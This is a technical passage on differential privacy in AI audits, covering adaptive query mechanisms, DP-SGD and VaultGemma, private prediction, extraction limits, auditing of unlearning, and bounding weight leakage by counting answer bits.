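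If the regulator wants only 20 ranges, independent noise of at most 24 is enough. The tree is better only above about 200 ranges.

### Three ways to receive queries

Bun, Steinke and Ullman (2016), in *Make Up Your Mind*, distinguish three settings:

- offline, where the mechanism receives all the queries at once;
- online, where the auditor fixes the queries beforehand but the mechanism must answer each one before it sees the next;
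- adaptive, where the auditor chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.

A regulator who works through a checklist one item at a time is in the online setting. If the mechanism must handle any statistical query, the three settings are essentially equivalent, because the best guarantees for adaptive queries match the proven limits for offline ones. Private multiplicative weights is one mechanism that achieves such guarantees.

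### Private multiplicative weights

The median mechanism, which Roth and Roughgarden (2009) presented in *Interactive Privacy via the Median Mechanism*, was the first to exploit correlations among queries in an interactive setting. Hardt and Rothblum (2010), in *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis*, achieved smaller errors with a faster method. Their mechanism keeps a public estimate of the log, which consists of a weight for every possible record. The benefits log has 4,096 possible records, and at the start all of them have the same weight. For each query, the mechanism does the following:

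1. It computes the exact answer on the log and adds Laplace noise.
2. It computes the answer on the public estimate.
3. If the two are close, it returns the estimate's answer and leaves the weights alone.
4. If they are far apart, it returns the noisy answer and corrects the weights. When the estimate's answer is too high, it slightly lowers the weight of every record the query counts. When the answer is too low, it lowers the weights of the others. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
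5. If the number of corrections exceeds about n√(log N), where N is the number of possible records, it stops.

The initial estimate implies that half of all claims came with translated documents. If the true share is 11%, the first correction lowers the weights of those records by 1.7%, and the estimated share falls only to 49.6%.

The number of corrections is limited because each one brings the estimate closer to the log. Hardt and Rothblum measure the distance between the two by relative entropy, which starts at no more than log N, can't fall below zero, and drops by at least √(log N)/n with each correction. *Iterative Constructions and Private Data Release* (Gupta, Roth and Ullman, 2011) places the method in a general framework in which an error target of a allows at most 4 log N/a² corrections. For an error of 10 percentage points on the benefits log, the limit is about 3,300 corrections,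 however many queries the auditor sends. As with Thresholdout, queries that lead to no correction add almost nothing to the privacy loss.

For k adaptive queries, Hardt and Rothblum prove that, except with probability β, every answer is within a constant times

log(1/δ) · (log N)^(1/4) · (log k + log(1/β)) / (ε√n)

of the exact answer on the log. The number of queries enters only through its logarithm, but the constant is enormous. With the settings in their proof, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, guaranteeing 1,000 answers to within 10 percentage points would take about 35 billion records.

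Later analyses reduced the error to roughly the square root of √(log N) · log k / n. Without constants and privacy parameters, this formula gives an error on the benefits log of 4.5 percentage points for 1,000 queries and 6.3 points for a million. Independent Gaussian noise with ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 1.7 points for 1,000 queries and 53 points for a million. The method is therefore useful for an automated auditor that sends huge numbers of queries, but not for a regulator who sends a few dozen.

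The running time per query grows in proportion to N. A computer can easily update 4,096 weights, but records with 40 yes/no facts would need more than a trillion. Hardt and Rothblum also describe a faster version that keeps weights for only a random sample of the possible records. It works if no single kind of record is too common in the population, but they guarantee its accuracy only for queries fixed in advance.

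### Queries for which the setting matters

The three settings are no longer equivalent when the auditor may use only certain kinds of query. Bun and colleagues showed a difference between offline and online queries using what they call prefix queries. Each record is a string of bits, and a query lists some strings and asks what share of records begin with one of them. An offline mechanism can shorten each record to the longest listed string that the record begins with, without changing any answers. This leaves so few possible records that the mechanism can answer a number of queries exponential in √n.

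An online mechanism can't shorten the records, because it has to answer each query before receiving the strings that later queries list. Bun and colleagues construct a sequence in which the text of each query reveals the answers to earlier queries but not its own. They prove that no differentially private mechanism can accurately answer more than about n² of these queries, and adding independent noise to each answer already achieves about that many.

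"Make Up Your Mind" separates online from adaptive queries by using queries that don't ask for an average. Suppose each person in the log has one secret bit. Each query names some lists and asks for a list of guesses at the bits that is slightly better than chance but otherwise as unrelated as possible to the named lists. If the queries are fixed in advance, the mechanism can answer exponentially many of them with a single list in which each guess has a 55% chance of being right. But an adaptive auditor can name all the earlier answers as lists to avoid, which forces the mechanism to make fresh guesses every time. After 100 answers, a majority vote among the guesses is right for about 84% of people. Differential privacy doesn't allow the secret bits to be recovered this accurately, so a differentially private mechanism can answer only a constant number of such queries.

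Bun and colleagues call both families somewhat contrived, so they also studied threshold queries, such as the share of claims below a given amount. A mechanism can answer exponentially more of these offline than online when δ = 0, but when δ is positive it can answer exponentially many even if the auditor chooses them adaptively. Bun and colleagues did not settle whether the online and adaptive settings differ for statistical queries in general.

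### Factorizing the matrix one row at a time

Nikolov and colleagues showed that a factorization mechanism can work online, without having the whole query matrix in advance. When a query arrives, their mechanism adds strategy queries if necessary, answers them with independent noise, and combines the noisy answers it has released so far. It can't change earlier strategy queries, because their answers are already public. The mechanism starts with a guess for γ₂(Q) and doubles it whenever it turns out to be too low for the queries so far, so it doesn't need to know how many queries will come.

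The error stays within logarithmic factors of what the best offline factorization would give, the largest of which is (log N)³. The privacy guarantee still holds when queries are adaptive, but the accuracy guarantee doesn't. Suppose an answer combines 10,000 noisy values with weights of +0.01 or −0.01. If the auditor fixed the signs beforehand, most of the errors cancel and the total noise is the same as in one value. But an auditor who can guess the direction of each error, perhaps by comparing the answers with figures known from elsewhere, can choose signs that make the errors add up to a total about 80 times as large. The coin-flip rule exploited chance patterns in the data in the same way.

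Nikolov and colleagues also give a mechanism for adaptive queries on small datasets, based on the median mechanism. With n records, its error falls as 1/√n for the hardest sets of queries and as n^(−2/3) for the easiest. If the easiest sets are fixed in advance, the best possible error is about 1/n. For 10,000 records, ignoring other factors, the adaptive mechanism's error is 1 percentage point for the hardest sets and 0.2 for the easiest, compared with 0.01 for the easiest sets fixed in advance.

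### A layered estimate for adaptive queries

Nikolov and Tang achieved nearly the same accuracy for adaptive queries in *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (November 2026). They treat the exact answers to all the strategy queries as the coordinates of one point in a high-dimensional space. Adding or removing a record moves this point by at most 1. Each of the auditor's queries corresponds to a direction in the space.

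The mechanism keeps a public estimate of the point. It also divides the space into layers, all at right angles to one another, and initially every direction belongs to the first layer. For each query, it goes through the layers in order:

1. It takes the part of the query's direction that lies in the layer.
2. It tests, with fresh Laplace noise, whether the estimate is close to the true point along that direction.
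3. If so, it goes on to the next layer.
4. If not, it releases the noisy true value, moves the estimate to exactly that value along this direction, and transfers the direction to the next layer.

After the last layer, the mechanism computes its answer from the estimate. Along each part of the query's direction, the estimate was either already close or has just been corrected, so the accuracy guarantee holds whichever direction the auditor chooses.

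Because the layers are at right angles to each other, a correction in one doesn't disturb the others. Within a layer, the mechanism corrects each direction at most once. One claimant's total influence therefore counts at most once per layer, so the privacy loss depends on the number of layers instead of the number of queries. There are few layers because a correction removes an error at least three times as large as the noise it can leave behind. This is a factor of nine in squared distance, so from the third layer on, each layer receives at most a ninth as many directions as the one before. Six layers are enough for 10,000 queries, and a million queries need eight.

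The largest error in a count is at most γ₂(Q) times a power of log N and some smaller factors. This answers the question that Bun and colleagues left open, but only for large datasets, where the best factorization is close to the best private mechanism of any kind. Measured as a count, the error of private multiplicative weights grows with √n, while the error of a factorization doesn't depend on n, so factorization has the smaller error only when n is larger than roughly the square of γ₂(Q).

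The logarithmic factors are also large in practice. If the constants are 1, (log N)³ is about 575 for the 4,096 possible records of the benefits log and about 21,000 for records with 40 yes/no facts. Independent noise grows as the square root of the number of queries, so even for the most favourable queries on the benefits log, the new guarantee would be better only after about 330,000 queries.

Some logarithmic loss is unavoidable. Nikolov and Tang prove that for every private online mechanism there is a sequence of queries on which its error exceeds γ₂(Q) by a factor of order √(log N)/log log N. Their proof uses a binary search, in which each threshold query halves the range and the next query depends on which half is chosen. The sequence always continues in the half that makes the factorization worse. An offline mechanism could prepare for this path because it would see all the queries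 in advance. The loss occurs even if the auditor fixes the sequence beforehand, so it comes from receiving queries one by one, not from adaptivity. For records with 40 yes/no facts, the formula gives a factor of only 1.6, which leaves a wide gap between this bound and 21,000.

Nikolov and Tang expected to prove that adaptive queries are much harder to answer than queries fixed in advance. While they worked on the proof, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proposed an algorithm that showed their intended counterexample did not work. The model also suggested the layers and the correction in a single step.

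By the transfer theorem, their result also bounds the population error. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound for k queries is √(γ₂(Q)/n) instead of k^(1/4)/√n. This is an improvement when the queries overlap as the date ranges do, but not when γ₂(Q) is close to √k.

### Rounds of adaptivity

Most audits are only partly adaptive. An auditor may send a batch of queries, study the answers and then send another batch. An audit has r rounds of adaptivity if its k queries fall into r batches and the queries in each batch depend only on earlier batches. The coin-flip rule needed only two rounds, one for all the attributes and one for the finished rule. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* that, with exact answers, this second round is enough to raise the largest possible error from about √(log k/n) to √(k/n).

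A mechanism that is given r can achieve a smaller error. Liu and colleagues give an error of order r√(log k)/√n and attribute it to Dwork and colleagues, whose 2014 theorem is stronger, with an error of order √(r log k/n). If the mechanism is told where each round ends, it can use a fresh part of the data for each round.

Dwork and colleagues also give a method, EffectiveRounds, that works when only a limit on the number of rounds is known. It answers from one part of the data and uses the sparse vector technique to check each answer against a separate part. When a check fails, it discards the current part and moves on to the next. A new round therefore uses up data only if it causes overfitting.

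Liu and colleagues compared data splitting, Thresholdout and Gaussian noise in experiments. In a two-round analysis that resembled the coin-flip rule, with 400 attributes, data splitting gave the lowest error. Gaussian noise did best in a 400-round analysis where each query depended on the answers before it. It also did best in a larger test that refined a logistic regression model over 1,000 rounds, with a typical error of 0.014, compared with 0.209 for data splitting, 0.210 for Thresholdout and 0.216 for exact answers.

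### Counting the rounds before a program runs

If the auditor submits a program, as in OpenMined's set-up, software can calculate an upper limit on the number of rounds before the program runs on the data. Liu and colleagues built a tool called AdaptFun that does this. It draws a graph with a node for each assignment in the program and marks the nodes that send queries. An arrow connects two nodes if the value of one can affect the value of the other or whether it runs at all. AdaptFun also calculates the maximum number of times each node can run. The limit on rounds is the largest number of query nodes that any path through the graph can pass, counting repeats. In the two-round analysis, the 400 queries in the loop don't affect one another, so AdaptFun correctly calculates two rounds instead of 401.

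The limit was tight for most of the 25 programs in the test. AdaptFun took about a second to analyse a 502-line program with 326 queries, and correctly found 12 rounds. It overestimates when a program alternates between two branches, because it allows for both running every time. Three programs with several nested loops took too long to analyse, but a coarser version of the tool handled each in a fraction of a second.

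Liu and colleagues choose a mechanism by comparing √k with r√(log k). They use data splitting if √k is much larger, Gaussian noise if it is much smaller, and Thresholdout if the two are close. The rule gave the best mechanism in most of their tests. It failed for a decision tree with 1,000 rounds, where splitting had a lower error (1.283) than Gaussian noise (1.379). They call the rule rough because it leaves out the constants, which are very large for Thresholdout.

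### An audit in three stages

The regulator's 54-count search of the benefits log has three rounds, so √k is 7.3 and r√(log k) is 6.0, and the rule suggests Thresholdout. But on a log of 10,000 records, Thresholdout's formula gives no useful guarantee, while splitting the log by round works well. If each round uses a different third of the records, all 54 shares are within 3.4 percentage points of their population values with 95% probability. The margin would be 2 points for a fixed list and 14 points for splitting by query. The regulator could also save half the records for the last round, which would reduce that round's margin to 2.8 points.

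The regulator must state in advance the number of stages and the maximum number of queries in each, but doesn't have to name any groups. The mechanism must withhold each stage's answers until all of that stage's queries have arrived. For a margin of 10 points, a three-stage search needs about 1,150 records if the mechanism is given the stage boundaries, compared with more than two million for EffectiveRounds by Dwork and colleagues' formula.

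Splitting the log protects validity but not privacy, so the mechanism still has to add noise. Each claimant's record is used in only one stage, so every stage can use the full privacy budget. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the 20 counts in the first stage need noise of 24, which is 0.7 percentage points for a rate computed on a third of the log. If all 54 counts used the whole log and shared the budget equally, the noise would be 39, or 0.4 points. Splitting increases the relative noise, but the noise is still small compared with the sampling margin of 3.4 points.

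Each stage's queries arrive together, as in the offline setting, so the mechanism can use overlaps among them. Under the add/remove relation, for example, the first stage's 20 counts use only as much of the budget as ten would, so the noise can fall from 24 to 17.

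## Can a privacy budget protect the training data of the audited model?

Noise that hides a claimant in the audit log does little to protect the people whose data trained the model. One logged claim can change a count by at most 1, but nobody knows a similarly small limit on how much one training record can change it.

Suppose the welfare agency trained its model on 100,000 old case files, including Mrs Y's. If 100 wrong flags depended on her file, leaving it out would change the count by 100, and Laplace noise of scale 2 would allow a probability ratio of e^50 instead of e^0.5. To cover the worst case, in which all 10,000 logged decisions depend on her file, the noise would need a scale of 20,000 at ε = 0.5. In some simple models, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, the effect of one record shrinks in proportion as the training set grows. Researchers have no comparable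 limit for large neural networks trained in the usual way.

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot the same prompt 1,000 times and asks how many replies contain a certain phone number. If the model memorized the number from one web page, the count might be 900, and otherwise it would be 0. Noise of a few units would not hide this difference.

The developer can limit each training record's influence while training the model or when the model answers queries. Alternatively, the developer can let the auditor query the training data instead of the model.

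### Training with differential privacy

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Training changes the model's weights in many small steps. For each training example, a calculation gives the gradient, which shows how to adjust the weights to predict that example better. In each step, DP-SGD does the following:

1. It draws a random batch, which each example enters with the same small probability.
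2. It computes each example's gradient separately and shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C. This is called clipping.
3. It adds up the gradients, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every coordinate, and uses the result to update the weights.
4. It adds the privacy loss of the step to a running total.

Clipping provides the small sensitivity that ordinary training lacks. Whatever an example contains, it can move the sum by at most C.

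The largest published case is VaultGemma, an open language model from Google with one billion weights. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch, where a sequence is 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The noise had a standard deviation of 0.61C. The corpus of 13 trillion tokens fills about 12.7 billion sequences, so a given sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering each batch, and training used it about four times. With this noise, a single use in a known step would give an ε of about 11. The whole training run has a much stronger guarantee, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, because an attacker doesn't know which steps used the sequence.

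The batches have to be this large because the noise affects all one billion weights. The noise has a total length of about 19,000C, while the gradients in a batch add up to at most 518,000C, and to far less when they point in different directions. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) advise developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without differential privacy.

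The trained weights are themselves a differentially private output, so every later query is post-processing. An auditor can send any number of prompts, choose them adaptively based on earlier replies, or inspect the weights directly, and the privacy loss for the training data stays at ε = 2.

The audit still needs to add noise to its answers to protect the claimants in the audit log, because the log was not used in training. A person whose data is in both the training set and the log loses some privacy through the model and some through the audit. If each guarantee covers all of that person's data, a model with ε = 2 and an audit with ε = 1 give a total ε of 3 under basic composition.

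A developer can't add this protection to a finished model. If the developer uses DP-SGD only for fine-tuning (later training on a smaller, specialised dataset), the original corpus remains unprotected. The VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security. VaultGemma's own guarantee doesn't cover its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because Google reused one it had built without differential privacy.

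### How much quality VaultGemma lost

The VaultGemma report compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
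| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna say the overall quality is comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. Quality drops most on trivia, which depends on individual facts.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of claims by VaultGemma, the private model, and 50.4% of claims by Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though OpenAI trained it before the articles existed, while VaultGemma's training data probably included them. VaultGemma made false statements about what it hadn't learned instead of leaving it out.

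They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts to find out how often a fact must appear for the model to learn it. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts even at that frequency. The dataset was tiny, and the noise added for privacy does far more damage there than in a corpus of billions of sequences. VaultGemma has an ε of 2 and still learned enough facts to answer one trivia question in nine.

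Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page lists posts up to October 2026 but no larger successor to VaultGemma. In the June talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the software library behind VaultGemma as a tool for fine-tuning models on companies' own data. An auditor querying a large current model therefore can't expect its training to have limited the privacy loss.

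### Private prediction

A developer can also train models in the ordinary way and add noise only to their answers. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known design, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). The developer divides the training data into separate parts and trains a model, called a teacher, on each. For every query, each teacher votes for an answer. The mechanism then adds noise to the vote counts and returns the answer with the highest noisy count.

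Mrs Y's file is in only one part, so it can influence only one teacher. Even if that teacher memorized her whole file, it could change only one vote per query. Queries therefore have the small sensitivity that a single model lacks, but each one now uses up part of the privacy budget.

Suppose the agency splits its 100,000 files among 250 teachers, and the regulator has a budget of ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁶. Answering 100 queries under zCDP accounting requires adding noise with a standard deviation of 76 to each vote count. If 200 teachers vote to flag a claim and 50 vote against, the mechanism returns the majority's answer 92% of the time. For 1,000 queries, the standard deviation rises to 239 and the mechanism returns the majority's answer 67% of the time.

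A regulator usually wants a rate rather than a decision on one claim. Each teacher could process the regulator's own test cases and report its false-positive rate. Changing one training file changes the average of the 250 rates by at most 0.4 percentage points, so Laplace noise with a scale of 0.8 points gives ε = 0.5. A long search that released 54 such rates would still need Gaussian noise of about 16 points on each to stay within the budget of ε = 1. Using more teachers would reduce the noise, but each would learn from fewer files.

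When nearly all teachers agree on a query, the accounting can count a smaller privacy loss, because one vote hardly matters. This smaller figure depends on the training data, however, so the mechanism can't simply publish it. The formal guarantee holds whether or not an attacker chooses the queries, but in attacks simulated by Chadha and colleagues, much more information leaked when the attacker could choose them, as an adaptive auditor does.

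To avoid using up privacy budget on every query, the developer can use the noisy votes to label public examples and train a new model, called a student, on them. The student's answers are post-processing of those votes, so the auditor can query it without limit. But if the agency uses a single model trained on all 100,000 files, an auditor who tests the teachers or the student may miss that model's faults. The findings apply directly only if the agency also uses the private version to decide claims.

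### Querying the corpus directly

Some questions are only about the training data, such as how many documents are in Welsh or contain medical records. For these questions, the corpus takes the place of the audit log. A count of documents has sensitivity 1, and noise of a few units is negligible in a corpus of billions. Every answer uses some of the budget, and the same rules for adaptive queries apply. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and OpenMined have run trial queries on a training corpus.

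An auditor can use such counts to find that a benchmark's questions appear in thousands of documents, a sign of contamination, but not that one question appears in one document. The counts also don't measure what the model learned, since two models trained on the same corpus can differ in what they memorize and in how they treat a group of people. The corpus may even differ from the mixture a model was trained on. VaultGemma's mixture, for example, repeated some documents up to seven times.

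### One record, many copies

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers a single training sequence rather than a person or a fact. Google's software packed short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. Each copy of a repeated document counted as a separate record. If someone's letter filled one sequence and the training mixture included it seven times, the guarantee for the letter is ε = 14 with δ of about 0.00002, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of 1.2 million. Most sources supplied each document fewer than three times, but the corpus can also contain copies and paraphrases from different websites.

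Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma essentially can't supply a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. They say that protection for each user would be better where the developer can tell which data belong to whom.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, notes that most papers on private synthetic text don't discuss what unit they protect. Small units such as paragraphs make the dataset seem larger, so the same ε needs less noise, but the guarantee is weaker.

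In a benefits log, the agency can group all of one claimant's records. Text is harder to group by person because people write about each other. In an example from *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob tells Charlie. A guarantee that covers everything Alice wrote doesn't cover Bob's message to Charlie. The ideal unit of protection would be the secret itself, wherever it appears, but software can't reliably find every sentence that alludes to it.

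A fact can be repeated many times without being public. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about shell companies, for over a year before publication. A model trained on their emails could have learned the names of suspects from many separate messages, even with a strong privacy guarantee for each message.

### What the guarantee says about extraction

An attacker may want to recover a secret from the training data, such as the rest of a line that begins with a person's name. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove how far differential privacy prevents this. Their attacker may send any number of adaptive prompts and then submits a list of guesses. Let κ be the highest chance that a list of the same length would contain the secret if the attacker had everything else they know but no access to a model trained on it. With an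 (ε, δ) guarantee, the chance of success is at most

δ + e^ε · κ.

When κ is large, the limit 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − κ) is tighter for δ = 0. For one guess and ε = 2, the limits are:

| Secret | Chance without the model | Highest chance with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random six-digit code | 0.0001% | 0.0007% |
| Birthday, without the year | 0.27% | 2.0% |
| One of ten equally likely districts | 10% | 74% |
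| Yes/no fact | 50% | 93% |

Che and colleagues construct private mechanisms that reach these limits, so no better general guarantee is possible. An ε of 2 gives excellent protection to a random password but weak protection to a diagnosis that an attacker could guess anyway. κ also includes whatever the rest of the corpus reveals, so if other documents repeat the secret, κ may be close to 1 and the limit is useless.

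The same formula limits what an auditor can conclude from an extraction test. Auditors often plant a made-up secret, called a canary, in the training data and try to recover it. Recovering it is evidence against the developer's privacy claim only if the success rate is higher than the claim allows for a secret that easy to guess. In one experiment at ε = 1, the attacker had four guesses and recovered an easily guessed canary 41% of the time. Guessing without the model would have worked 35.5% of the time, and the guarantee allowed up to 76%, so the result didn't contradict it. With a random canary with 1,024 possible values, the success rate was 1%.

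Che and colleagues found the same effect when they fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small open language model, with ε = 4. Guesses based only on what was plausible reproduced 32% of the easier canaries and none of the 39 harder ones. An auditor therefore needs long, random canaries and has to report how likely a lucky guess was.

A failed attempt to extract training data doesn't prove that a model is safe either. Other common tests measure how well the model predicts a text, and Che and colleagues show that these can give the opposite result from an extraction test on the same model. None of the audits they tried caught every leak they had planted.

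Training with differential privacy can protect more than the theorem guarantees. Che and colleagues measured no memorization in 28 fine-tuning settings, with ε from 0.05 to 16 and up to eight copies of each canary. Without differential privacy, memorization rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.552 for eight, on a scale from 0 to 1. Google likewise prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and never obtained the next 50, even approximately. All the earlier Gemma models reproduced some passages.

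### Asking whether one record was used

Suppose Mrs Y complains that the agency trained its model on her file without permission, and the regulator queries the model to find out. Differential privacy is designed to hide whether her file was used. If a test on the model's answers has a 1% false positive rate, a guarantee of ε = 2 means that it can detect real use at most 7.4% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.1%, hardly better than making an accusation at random 1% of the time. No choice of prompts can get around these limits, because further processing of a differentially private output can't weaken the guarantee.

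The limit is much looser for large collections. The guarantee for a publisher's archive of 1,000 articles is 1,000 times weaker in ε than the guarantee for a single article, so it no longer rules out a reliable test of whether the developer used the archive. An auditor can therefore investigate the use of an archive while the guarantee still protects each article.

An auditor also can't be certain how much a record influenced a model trained without differential privacy. Measuring that influence requires comparing models trained with and without the record, and only one of them exists. Che and colleagues prove that queries to a single released model can't determine the influence in general. Researchers usually train comparison models on similar data, which is expensive for a large system.

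The agency could instead look up Mrs Y's file in its training records and tell her the exact result. This wouldn't violate her privacy, but the agency would have to confirm her identity, and she would have to trust its records.

### Checking that a record was deleted

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people request the deletion of their data. Retraining a large model without one person's data is expensive, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which changes the existing model to remove the data's influence. A common definition requires the changed model to be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from a model trained without the deleted data.

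A model trained with differential privacy already meets this definition for any one record, at the same ε and δ, before the developer changes anything. The regulator therefore can't tell from such a model whether the agency processed Mrs Y's request. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different datasets can produce the same model even without differential privacy. It concludes that an auditor can check only whether the developer carried out a particular procedure.

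When deletion leaves a trace in the model, looking for that trace can expose other people's data. *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* (Tang, Joshi and Kundu, 2026) considers a developer who may carry out only a fraction h of the required change, and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the remaining records. The auditor knows which records the developer should have deleted and receives noisy answers from the model.

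Deleting a set of records pushes the weights in some direction. Keeping another person's record also pushes them in some direction, and if the two are similar, a query that detects one also detects the other. Let a be the probability that the audit passes a developer who did only part of the work, and b the probability that it fails one who did all of it. Tang and colleagues prove that the auditor's advantage over random guessing about the other person's record is at least

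min(r, 1) · (1 − a − b) − error terms.

Here r is the similarity of the two directions, multiplied by the strength of that person's record relative to the deleted set and divided by 1 − h. Adding noise to the answers makes the auditor worse at inferring who is in the data, but also worse at detecting incomplete deletion, so it doesn't remove the conflict.

The proof covers models whose training has a single best solution, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and queries the auditor chooses without targeting the other person. In experiments with such models, most remaining records had a similarity near zero, so the audit revealed little about them. For the most exposed record, r was at least about 0.2 when the deleted set was up to a tenth of the data. An audit with 5% error rates would then give an advantage of at least 0.18, before subtracting the error terms. Those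 terms shrink as the training set grows, but so does the trace of a small deletion, so the theorem alone doesn't show how large the leak is in a particular audit. Tang and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on shopping records and images, and observed the same conflict.

*Deletion You Can Check* (2026) points out that a membership test doing no better than chance is weak evidence of deletion, because a stronger attack might succeed. Statistical comparisons also require a lot of resources for large models. Google Research explains that an auditor needs many samples to distinguish a real failure from random variation.

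The developer has more information than an outside auditor because it can compare the model before and after deletion. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) uses this comparison to produce evidence of deletion that the public cannot see. The method measures how much deletion lowers the probability that the model assigns to a text. The drop should be large for deleted texts and almost zero for others. Outsiders could use this gap to learn whose data the developer deleted, so a filter hides it from ordinary users.

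In tests on language models, this gave clear evidence of deletion and made the deleted texts harder for outsiders to identify. However, the developer calculates the evidence itself, so a regulator who distrusts the developer gains little. The system also still writes its replies with the original model, which learned from the deleted data, and the filter only blocks replies to which the new model assigns too low a probability. The agency would therefore still be using a model trained on Mrs Y's file, even if her file no longer appeared in the replies.

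## Can a privacy budget protect the model's weights?

Differential privacy makes it hard to detect any one record among many, such as Mrs Y's file among 100,000, but the model's weights are a single secret with a single owner. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists proprietary information about models alongside individual records among the things that privacy methods should protect, but the usual budget doesn't measure the loss of that information. Suppose the regulator asks how wide the layers of the agency's model are. Changing one claimant's record in the log doesn't change the model, so this query has sensitivity zero, and the mechanism could answer it exactly without using any of the budget.

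Training a model with differential privacy doesn't protect its weights either. Google could publish VaultGemma's weights without weakening the model's privacy guarantee, because the guarantee covers training sequences. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) distinguishes data privacy, which obscures values that belong to individuals, from model privacy, which protects a finished model, whether or not it was trained privately.

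### The whole model as one record

A developer could instead treat the entire model as one record, so that any two models count as neighbours. Replacing one model with another can change the false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, so at ε = 1 the Laplace noise needs a scale of 100 percentage points, as large as the full range of possible rates.

A cleverer mechanism can't solve this. Suppose the regulator's test wrongly raises an alarm for a compliant model 5% of the time. The probability of an alarm can differ between any two models by at most a factor of e^ε, so with ε = 1 and δ = 0,

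Pr[alarm | violating model] ≤ e^ε · Pr[alarm | compliant model] = 2.72 × 5% ≈ 14%.

On average, at least 86 of every 100 violating models would pass. The same formula limited the regulator's chance of finding out whether the agency had used Mrs Y's file, which was the purpose of the guarantee in that case. Here, the guarantee hides whether the model breaks the rules, which the audit is meant to determine.

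To catch 95% of violating models with 5% false alarms, the audit would need an ε of at least 2.9. Ten separate findings with that accuracy would bring the total ε to about 29 under basic composition, which allows the probability of a given set of answers to differ between two models by a factor of about six trillion.

### Counting bits

The developer can instead limit the total number of bits in the answers. If the answers in an audit total b bits, they can increase even an adaptive auditor's chance of guessing any secret about the model by at most a factor of 2^b.

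An attacker with no access to the mechanism could make up all b bits by flipping coins. The attacker then follows the auditor's strategy, using the made-up answers to choose each query and the final guess. With probability 2^(−b), every coin flip matches the real answer, and the attacker does exactly as well as the auditor. The chance of success without access is therefore at least 2^(−b) times the chance with access. This argument doesn't depend on the content of the queries, so it holds even if the auditor's programs can read the weights. The earlier guarantee against overfitting also came from counting possible transcripts.

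This limit suits an audit better than differential privacy does. An exact yes/no answer, like an exact count, violates ε-differential privacy for every ε, but it can at most double the chance of guessing any secret. The regulator can learn for certain that the model breaks a rule, while the developer reveals only one bit of information.

If an audit allows 1,000 answers of 16 bits each, the answers hold 2 kilobytes in total, or two billionths of a one-terabyte model. Sending out the whole model would take 500 billion such answers. Coarser answers hold fewer bits. A rate rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values, so the 54 shares in the search of the benefits log would hold about 360 bits, or 45 bytes.

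Bits add up across auditors, as privacy losses do, so five auditors who each receive 2 kilobytes of answers can hold at most 10 kilobytes if they pool them. The volume of output also limits a thief who controls the server and hides weights in its ordinary replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking the replies would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to over 200 days.

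### Secrets that fit in a few answers

Bit counting treats all bits alike, which is its weakness. Once the answers are longer than the secret, the limit no longer guarantees anything.

| Secret | Size in bits | 16-bit answers that could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer trained on a rival's outputs | 1 | 1 |
| Width of a layer, up to 32,767 | 15 | 1 |
| Encryption key | 256 | 16 |
| Every decision of the benefits model | 1,024 | 64 |
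| Page of design notes (2,000 characters) | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| One-terabyte model | 8 trillion | 500 billion |

The table includes the benefits model because size does little to protect a simple model. If it decides from the ten yes/no facts alone, there are only 1,024 kinds of claim, and a list with one decision for each describes its behaviour completely. An audit allowed to extract 2 kilobytes could extract 15 copies of that list.

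An attacker's prior knowledge also reduces how much is secret. The factor of 2^b multiplies the attacker's initial chance of guessing the secret. If a developer made its one-terabyte model by slightly adjusting a public one, a rival already knows most of it, and only the adjustments are secret.

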